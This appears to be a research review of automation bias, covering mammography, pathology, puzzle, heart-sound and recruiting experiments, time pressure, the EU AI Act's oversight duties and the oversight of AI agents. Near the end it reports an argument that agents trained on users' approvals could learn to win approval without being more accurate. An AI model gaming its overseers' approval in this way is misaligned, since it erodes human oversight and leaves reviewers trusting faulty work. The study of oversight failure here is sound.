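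Research on the first step began with people who supervise automated equipment. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which operators who missed a system's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the system was doing. Moving that display to the center of the screen did not solve the problem. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that airline pilots often did not check or register changes in the mode of their automated flight controls.

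Merritt and colleagues note that people neglect to check automation mainly when they have other work to do at the same time. This can be sensible, since checking a system that almost never fails takes attention away from that work. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check a system with how often they ideally should, instead of treating every missed failure as a sign of complacency. A deadline creates a similar conflict, because time spent checking one item leaves less for the next. A hurried reviewer might reasonably check a reliable program less, but would then miss more of its rare mistakes.

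### Looking without noticing

Gommers also divided the missed cancers into three groups. In the first, the radiologist never looked at the area with the cancer. In the second, the radiologist looked at it for no more than a second in total, which Gommers took to mean that they had not recognized it. In the third, they looked for longer and still decided not to recall the woman. Converting the published percentages into numbers of readings gives:

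| Outcome in 900 readings of mammograms with cancer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, never looked at the area | 21 | 10 |
| Missed, looked for up to one second | 50 | 24 |
| Missed, looked for longer | 94 | 81 |
| Recalled the woman | 735 | 785 |

Assuming the radiologists looked at every cancer they acted on, they looked at the right area in about 98% of readings without AI and 99% with it. So with no deadline, they rarely failed to look in the right place. They had looked at about nine in ten of the cancers they missed. The AI seems to have helped most with the first two kinds of error, although the mix of errors did not differ significantly with and without it.

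The boundaries between the groups are rough. A radiologist might notice a suspicious spot and dismiss it in half a second, or look at it for three seconds without seeing anything wrong. Gommers tried cutoffs of up to two seconds and got similar results. To allow for measurement error, Gommers also counted fixations up to three degrees beyond the edge of the cancer, so some of the radiologists recorded as looking at the cancer may have looked only near it.

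*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) describes an earlier study in which radiologists searching for lung cancer never fixated on about a third of the nodules they missed. Drew and Williams ran six experiments to test whether people would find more targets if an eye tracker showed them which areas they had or had not examined, and found that this feedback did not help.

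People who use automated aids can also look at information without noticing that it contradicts the aid. Lyell and colleagues describe studies in which some people made commission errors, meaning they followed the aid's incorrect advice, even though they had viewed all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that some operators viewed data that contradicted an aid's diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

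Such an operator may not have understood what the data meant, or may have understood it and assumed that the machine knew better. Eye movements would look much the same in both cases, so researchers could ask people afterward what the data showed. Operators who can't report the contradiction probably didn't notice it. A clearer display would probably help them, but not those who can report it and still didn't override the machine.

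### When the program is wrong

Gommers's first experiment mostly shows how people use a program that is right. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose mammograms on which the AI program was often wrong. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years of experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The program missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and marked harmless spots in 14 others.

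When the program missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked alone. They also made fewer fixations per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. Hall also reports that gaze changed only when the program was wrong.

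The 6% fall in the fixation rate is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in the number of cancers found. The rate also covers the whole search, so it doesn't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. And the program had correctly left only six of the mammograms unmarked, which is too few to conclude that readers search normally when there is nothing to mark, especially since they can't know at the time whether the program is right.

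Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose mammograms the program had marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone, so the false marks did not produce the expected commission errors. The program marked any spot that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers may have learned to give the marks little weight. Their fixations on the falsely marked mammograms were also slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers instead, which conflicts with the abstract by Taib and colleagues.

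Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round. That would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whatever the program marked. Because everyone worked without AI first, the experiment can't rule this out.

A second experiment by Gommers avoids this problem by varying the order. Nine Dutch radiologists examined 150 mammograms once without AI, once with AI marks that appeared on request, and once with AI marks that appeared immediately. The AI's score was misleading for 48 of the mammograms, either low for a woman with cancer or high for a woman without it.

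| Accuracy (.5 = guessing) | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 mammograms with good AI scores | .90 | .97 | .97 |
| 48 mammograms with misleading AI scores | .38 | .23 | .21 |

The radiologists did better with AI when its scores were good, but worse when the scores were misleading. They did worse than guessing on the misleading cases even without AI, so these mammograms tended to fool people as well as the program. The percentages imply that nine of the 48 were cancers. The radiologists detected these cancers in 27% of readings without AI, 20% when marks were available on request and 12% when marks were shown immediately, but with so few cancers the differences were not statistically significant.

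Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks on request, but waiting for them gave no measurable protection. The program's overall risk category appeared immediately in both AI conditions, so the radiologists always knew it before they began to search. Hiding the category until they had formed their own opinion would be a better test of whether timing matters.

These experiments include far more machine errors than a radiologist would normally see. In everyday use, the benefit of a program's correct advice can outweigh the harm of its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening by two radiologists. The share of cancers that screening caught rose from 74% to 81%. Radiologists can therefore find more cancers overall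 while becoming worse at finding the ones that the program misses.

### Whether experience protects people from wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience helps radiologists resist wrong advice. As Sánchez describes the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong.

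| Experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of experience. The most experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

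The table compares ratings made with wrong advice to ratings made with correct advice, and the radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice. Some of the gap therefore reflects help from correct advice, so the harm from wrong advice, relative to working alone, was probably smaller than the gap. A wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that the advice was wrong much more often than that of programs in clinical use, and that no patients depended on the results.

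The radiologists may have searched less carefully, or they may have searched normally and then deferred to the system. The experiment did not track eye movements, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. According to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, the researchers planned to use eye tracking to learn more about this. Dratsch also suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching people how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

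People defer to wrong advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a chatbot's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, we can't tell from this trial whether it reduced the effect.

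Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) give reasons to expect weaker automation bias at work. Their paper, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people who used AI to analyze information or make decisions. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their real work. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs.

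Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check the AI carefully. Online workers are often paid by the task, which rewards them for finishing quickly. But in many of the studies that found bias, participants also had to predict uncertain future events, and predictions are harder to check than statements about the present. The survey sorts studies by whether they found bias and does not combine the sizes of the effects, so it can't separate the influence of expertise, motivation and difficulty.

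In the mammography experiments, wrong output misled many radiologists and other trained screening readers, even though the task was close to their daily work. This suggests that expertise and a familiar task are not enough to protect people. The readers might be more careful with real patients, but they would also see fewer errors there, which could make them less watchful.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how easy the advice is to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot, while checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A cancer that the program fails to mark is also hard to catch, because nothing on the screen shows where to look. This would explain why the readers tested by Taib and colleagues rejected many false marks but missed so many unmarked cancers. Reviewers of AI-written code may likewise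 find it easier to check a suspicious line that a tool highlights than to notice a missing safety check that nothing points to, though the mammography experiments can't show this.

### Gaze as a measure of trust

Trust in a machine is the attitude that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers have to infer trust because they can't observe it directly. Most use questionnaires, but a single rating may miss how trust changes as people use a system, and asking repeatedly interrupts their work. An eye tracker can record continuously without interrupting them. Researchers use eye tracking to infer trust because people who trust a machine should check it less. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*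 an earlier study in which operators who reported more trust looked at the automation less often.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict trust from eye movements. Their participants watched a simulated surveillance map and decided whether to accept a program's alerts. The program was designed to be right 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every six decisions. The researchers then trained a statistical model to recognize from eye movements when people trusted the program too much, too little or about the right amount. The lengths of fixations and saccades were among the most useful measures.

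The model performed well, but the study is weak evidence that gaze measures trust in general. It used data from only ten people, and the researchers used a second model to estimate how trust changed between questionnaires, so some of the trust scores they tried to predict were themselves estimates.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of trust, partly because people look at things for other reasons. When the radiologists in Gommers's first experiment used AI, they looked longer at areas with cancer and looked at less of the rest of the image. They may have doubted the AI's marks and wanted to check them, or they may have trusted the marks to show them where to look. Experience also changes gaze, as people learn what they can skip.

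Whether a person trusts a machine too much also depends on how accurate the machine is. Checking one answer in twenty may be enough if the machine is almost always right but far too little if it is wrong half the time, even though the reviewer's eye movements would be the same.

A deadline makes gaze even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who distrusts a program but has no time to check it may look at the evidence as little as one who trusts it completely. To separate trust from haste, researchers would have to vary both the program's accuracy and the time allowed. A change in gaze probably reflects trust if people check more after learning that the program has become less accurate, with the same time available, but probably not if they check less only because the deadline is shorter.

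## Whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more machine errors

A deadline could affect whether reviewers look at the evidence, notice that it contradicts the machine's output, or override the machine. The mammography experiments had no deadlines, so they didn't measure this. To do so, researchers have to test people with and without a time limit, using machine advice that is sometimes wrong.

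### Estimating tumor cells in ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran such a test online with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells, a figure laboratories use to decide whether a sample contains enough tumor DNA for a genetic test. Everyone judged 20 images unaided and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

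The errors came from a real program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumor cells.

| | No limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the program (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
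| Average error with the program (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | .57 | .50 |
| Weight on the program's estimate | .41 | .48 |

On average, the program made the experts more accurate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time, both with and without the time limit. With so few cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

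The 7% also understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. For many of the 280 estimates in each condition, the program was right or the expert had already been wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgment. If it could have done so for only 60 estimates, for example, 19 reversals would be nearly a third of them.

However, experts' estimates vary even without advice. Someone who says 23% one day may say 27% two weeks later, so some of the reversals would probably have happened anyway. A control group that judged the images twice without the program would have shown how many reversals to expect.

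When wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the final estimates were 8 points further from the truth under the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because each condition had just 19 such cases and they varied widely. By a rough calculation, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

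### How advice can pull harder without causing more reversals

The evidence that the program's advice had more influence under the time limit comes from a model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × program's estimate

If w is 0, the person ignores the program, and if w is 1, they adopt its estimate completely. Suppose an expert correctly puts a sample at 20% tumor cells and the program's estimate is too high. Using the published weights of .41 without a limit and .48 with one, and letting the expert's own estimate take the remainder, the final estimates would be:

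| Program's estimate | Final estimate, no limit | Final estimate, ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| 31% | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| 40% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

The time limit moves every estimate closer to the program's, but it changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the final estimate crosses the 25% line. For this expert, that happens only if the program's estimate is between about 30.4% and 32.2%. Time pressure can therefore increase the influence of advice with little or no change in the number of overturned judgments.

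Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much each expert relied on the program. They divided the distance between the expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the program's. This measure rose from .48 to .54 under the time limit, a statistically significant difference.

Both results may exaggerate the effect. If an expert's first estimate of an image was also hurried, it was probably less reliable. The model would then give it less weight and the program more, even if the expert relied on the program no more than usual. A second look at the image could also bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to the program whenever the program was right. But the second look can't be the whole explanation, because experts also moved toward the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly.

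Giving advice about half the weight is sensible when two independent estimates are about equally good, and Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually give advice a weight of only about 30%. But the experts did not discount the bad estimates enough.

Experts relied on the program less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident in the answers they gave using the program relied on it more. This last result is hard to interpret, because agreeing with a program may be a cause of people's confidence as well as a result of it.

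### Solving puzzles against the clock

In another set of experiments, time pressure did make people accept more bad advice, at least when they saw the advice before answering. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people online to choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. Each alien had a best medicine and an inferior one that also worked. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason for each recommendation.

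In the study's second experiment, 316 participants worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no timer. Others saw the time left in the session and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. The advice appeared either with the puzzle or after people gave a first answer, which they could then change. In a mixed group, the timing of the advice varied from puzzle to puzzle, and some puzzles came without advice.

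| Advice | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Score: no timer / timer | Gave the same answer as bad advice: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 44 | .66 / .51 | not applicable |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76 / 41 | .77 / .74 | 41% / 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 / 55 | .79 / .76 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 76 / 54 | .73 / .73 | 50% / 44% |

Here, bad advice means a recommendation of the inferior or wrong medicine. When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer significantly increased how often people's answers matched bad advice. Of every 100 puzzles, 40 came with bad advice, and people's answers matched it on about 16 of those without a timer and about 24 with one.

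Hurried people also finished more puzzles. At the average speeds, someone in a hurry would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and match bad advice on about 7 of them, while someone without a timer would finish about 16 and match it on 2 or 3. When a reviewer handles more cases and checks each one less, the number of errors they miss per hour can rise far more than their error rate.

Despite this, hurried people with advice scored much higher than hurried people without it. The best medicine earned a full point and the inferior one earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored .70, compared with .51 for hurried people working alone. Time pressure can therefore make people miss more of a machine's errors even when they are better off using the machine.

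Some people who followed bad advice would probably have chosen the inferior medicine without it, and being in a hurry might make that choice more common. Researchers could estimate the effect of the advice itself by checking how often people without advice choose the same medicines.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Their answers did not match bad advice significantly more often with a timer (51% and 56% when the advice came first). But people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which would have hidden much of any difference between the blocks. This carryover also suggests that removing a deadline may not immediately restore careful checking.

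### Differences between people

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two groups by how often they followed bad advice. People in the high group during the first half of the session tended to stay there in the second half, with or without a timer.

The low group scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the high group generally did not beat the AI. This comparison is partly circular, since the researchers defined the low group by how well it avoided one kind of error. They therefore also grouped people by their performance in the first half of the session and scored them on the second half, and the result largely held.

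In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, people in the high group scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the advice and 55% when the advice came with the puzzle. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. An employer might therefore require only the reviewers who tend to accept bad advice to answer first. Identifying those reviewers would require test cases with known answers, and the study did not test choosing the type of help for each person in this way.

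No personality trait significantly predicted how much people relied on the AI, although the researchers measured each trait with only a few questions. They also report that people who relied more on the AI answered faster, with correlations of −.04 and −.02. Correlations that small would not be significant in groups of about 140, so the figures may be regression coefficients.

### Why earlier experiments disagree

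Older research gives conflicting answers about whether time pressure increases reliance on machines. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) and later papers, Rice and colleagues found that people under extreme time pressure relied more on automation. Relying on it more can improve results if the automation is more accurate than a hurried person.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with an automated aid of higher or lower reliability. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid. When the advice came afterward, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people who worked alone. People with an aid usually did worse than the aid would have done alone.

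Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. But in their abstract, Rieger and Manzey describe effects on performance, which could result from different patterns of reliance. When the advice came last, the shorter limit presumably made people's own inspections worse, as it did for people without an aid. If their final answers were no worse, the advice must have made up for the loss, and people may have relied on it more.

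Differences in study design could explain some of the disagreement. Rice and colleagues used extreme time pressure, and a person who can barely inspect an image has little to rely on except the advice. The effect may also depend on which part of the task the deadline shortens. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues describe, people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on their reliance.

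These results suggest that people under time pressure may rely more on whatever they take in first. They have less time to find evidence against advice they see at the start, or to revise a judgment they made before seeing the advice. This would fit the earlier experiments on framing and generosity, in which what people looked at first influenced their choices more when they were hurried. It remains a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in their tasks, how good the advice was and how tight the deadlines were.

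*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a newer experiment that, as the title indicates, supports Rice's side of the dispute. It concerns people who compare faces with the help of recognition software, as passport officers do. Those officers reportedly have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. People in laboratory studies usually take only 5 or 6 seconds to compare two faces, so a deadline of a few seconds may be harsher than the officers' target.

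### Recording the search as well as the answer

The idea that a deadline makes people look at less of the evidence, and so miss more of a machine's errors, is an inference from combining two sets of experiments. In the experiments on reliance, Rosbach, Swaroop and their colleagues varied the time available but did not record where people looked. The mammography researchers tracked gaze but set no deadline.

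Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, came closer by combining a deadline, an automated aid and a record of the search. Their 45 participants, all novices, had 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image for guns and knives. The program showed the whole image for a fifth of a second and then covered it, and participants used the mouse to move a window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time. In half the trials, an aid indicated before the search whether the bag contained a weapon.

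People with the shorter time limit were worse at detecting weapons and uncovered less of the bags without weapons. The aid was right only 85% of the time and lowered performance overall.

This is good evidence that a deadline cuts a search short even when people have a machine's advice. It is weaker evidence that they miss more of the machine's errors. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms but missed only one weapon. Each participant completed two blocks with the aid, so each saw only two bags in which it had missed a weapon. The mouse window also slowed the search and prevented people from using peripheral vision.

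### Giving people more time

More time lets people look at more evidence, look longer and reconsider. In the larger puzzle experiment, people who saw the advice right away spent 76 seconds per puzzle without a timer and 41 seconds with one. Without the timer, they followed less of the bad advice, but their average score was only .03 higher. An employer who needs to prevent rare, serious errors might consider that worth nearly twice the time, but one who cares about the average result might not.

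Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and were less influenced by the AI's suggestion. How the time limit changes may also matter, since people can carry hurried habits into a slower task, but the film experiment only partly supported tightening deadlines gradually.

When reviewers have too much output to check carefully, they can concentrate on the riskiest parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own. It says people cannot approve every action and proposes that they make decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers could relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable.

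For example, a reviewer with an hour for 120 actions has 30 seconds for each. If they check only the 20 riskiest, they have three minutes for each, but they won't catch any errors in the other 100. This works only if the ranking system identifies the dangerous actions. An agent's reliability record can also be misleading, because errors that hurried reviewers missed would count as successes.

### Judging before seeing the advice

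A reviewer who has to answer before seeing the machine's output must look at the evidence and form an opinion. This should help with looking and noticing, but it may not help with the last step, standing by that opinion when the machine disagrees.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The others had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

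The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong. Participants had no deadline and could replay the sounds as often as they liked.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent the drop. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. By a rough calculation, a gap this large in a single block could be due to chance, but it doesn't support judging first.

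The answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. But once the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60% or less, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones, because they gave up right answers they had reached by listening.

Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because they had heard it was 96% accurate. Afterward, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

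The trial exaggerated the problem in some ways, because a program that is wrong every time is unusual. The decline also always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed. Outside the trial, a deadline could make things worse by weakening people's first answers, or it could help by leaving them less time to change a correct one.

Judging first seemed more useful in the puzzle experiment. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice matched 44% of the bad advice, compared with 59% for those who saw it immediately, but they took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The two studies' results may differ because puzzle answers are easier to prove right. Someone who has solved a puzzle can go back to the rules and see that the AI is wrong, while someone who thinks they heard a heart murmur can only listen again. If so, judging first should help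 most when reviewers can check the answer against a clear standard, such as a figure in a company's accounts.

Even when people abandon their first answers, a record of those answers could reveal that a machine is failing. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the program's. If the program is 90% accurate, they will disagree with it on .75 × .1 + .25 × .9, or 30%, of the recordings. If its accuracy falls to zero, they will disagree on 75%. One doctor may blame the change on their own hearing, but a hospital that collects first answers from many doctors could see that something has gone wrong. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect such failures.

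### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Telling people to check a machine can make them look at more information without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to select five of ten applicants, using software that rated them. The researchers included three errors per job. The software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title.

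One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it.

People who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants for the first job, compared with 8 in the basic group. For the second job, they spent more time on transcripts of interviews that a chatbot had conducted. But they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

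For the second job, people did their extra checking in the chatbot transcripts, but they could discover the software's errors only on the pages about an applicant's background. A general instruction to check everything doesn't show people where errors are likely to be, and under a tight deadline it could leave them less time for the pages where errors can be found.

The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit, since all three groups chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. People who looked more closely at the background pages tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful or capable in other ways.

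The warned group rated its decisions higher than the basic group rated its own, though it chose no better. This is a possible drawback of warnings, since reviewers who feel they have checked thoroughly may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Earlier research that Kupfer and colleagues review was more encouraging. Making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to check the system did better than people who were only prompted to check it. Experiencing errors during training also made people rely on a system less later. But two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

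### Putting the evidence where people look first

If hurried reviewers stop early, software could show them the evidence before they stop. For example, it could put the debt figure from a company's accounts beside the figure in the machine's summary. Reviewers could then compare the two with a single eye movement, instead of finding and opening another document.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. In the experiments on generosity, changing which amount hurried people saw first changed their choices. Kupfer and colleagues cite a review which found that displaying a recommendation prominently affects automation bias. But a central position on the display did not stop operators from missing an automated system's failures, so placing evidence well does not ensure that people compare it with the machine's output.

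The software also can't simply display the evidence against its answer, because it usually doesn't detect when the answer is wrong. It could show the source of every claim, so that contrary evidence appears too. This would do little to help reviewers catch omissions, such as a cancer the software failed to mark.

Showing how a machine reached its advice may help people decide when to follow it. Tatasciore and Loft note in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that greater transparency can help people use automation more accurately. But under a deadline, reading a long explanation could leave less time for the evidence it is supposed to clarify.

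### What European law asks of human overseers

Some of these remedies bear on Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, under the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output.

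Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, so companies need to check the latest amended text for the current date.

The experiments suggest that people can have all of these abilities in principle and still miss errors. The participants in the heart-sound trial were free to override the AI, and those who judged first often already had the right answer. The recruiters who read a warning were more aware of possible errors but chose no better. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements each time they make a decision. Whether they can obviously depends in part on how much time they have for each case.

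### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply the problem to AI agents in a position paper that reports no new experiment. An agent may plan a task, use other software, change files and ask for approval along the way. Its user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more information than people can follow, and that repeated requests for approval lead people to stop reading them closely.

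They mainly argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. Users get less practice at the underlying task, lose track of what the agent is doing and become less able to step in when something goes wrong. The argument extends what psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, which is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases when it fails.

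They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident but faulty plan teaches the agent to produce more plans like it. Agents could then become better at getting approval without becoming more accurate. The argument is plausible, but it depends on developers treating approvals as evidence of quality without other checks.

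The evidence for the parts of this argument varies. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people lost skills or mistook fluent writing for accurate writing, but they also cite personal accounts and early brain-recording results. Sánchez, reviewing research on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent AI output makes automation bias more likely but found no study that tested this directly. Mitchell and colleagues also describe people as switching between fast and slow thinking, a disputed account of how deadlines affect people. Their main argument doesn't depend on this account, because people can lose skills or fail to keep up with an agent whether or not they have two kinds of thinking.

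They doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since people rarely study explanations closely and they can be wrong.

Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose change how the work is organized as well as what reviewers see on screen. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. Agents could group related actions for review, and software could check whatever doesn't require human judgment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people record their own view before they see the agent's, which did not help in the heart-sound trial published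 three months later. They did not test the remedies together, and some could conflict. Extra questions before each approval, for example, would take up time that a hurried reviewer needs to examine the evidence.

Employers could also measure whether oversight is working. It would be a warning sign if reviewers spent less and less time on each case while approving the same share, although practice also makes people faster, and the agent may have improved. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the output and count how many the reviewers catch.

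Measuring whether time pressure makes a reviewer miss more errors takes more than a handful of planted errors. If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% when the deadline tightens, they will catch about three of five planted errors instead of four, which could easily be chance. With 50 planted errors, they would catch about 30 instead of 40, a much clearer difference. The planted errors would also have to resemble the machine's real ones, including those that look plausible. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance instead of improving oversight.
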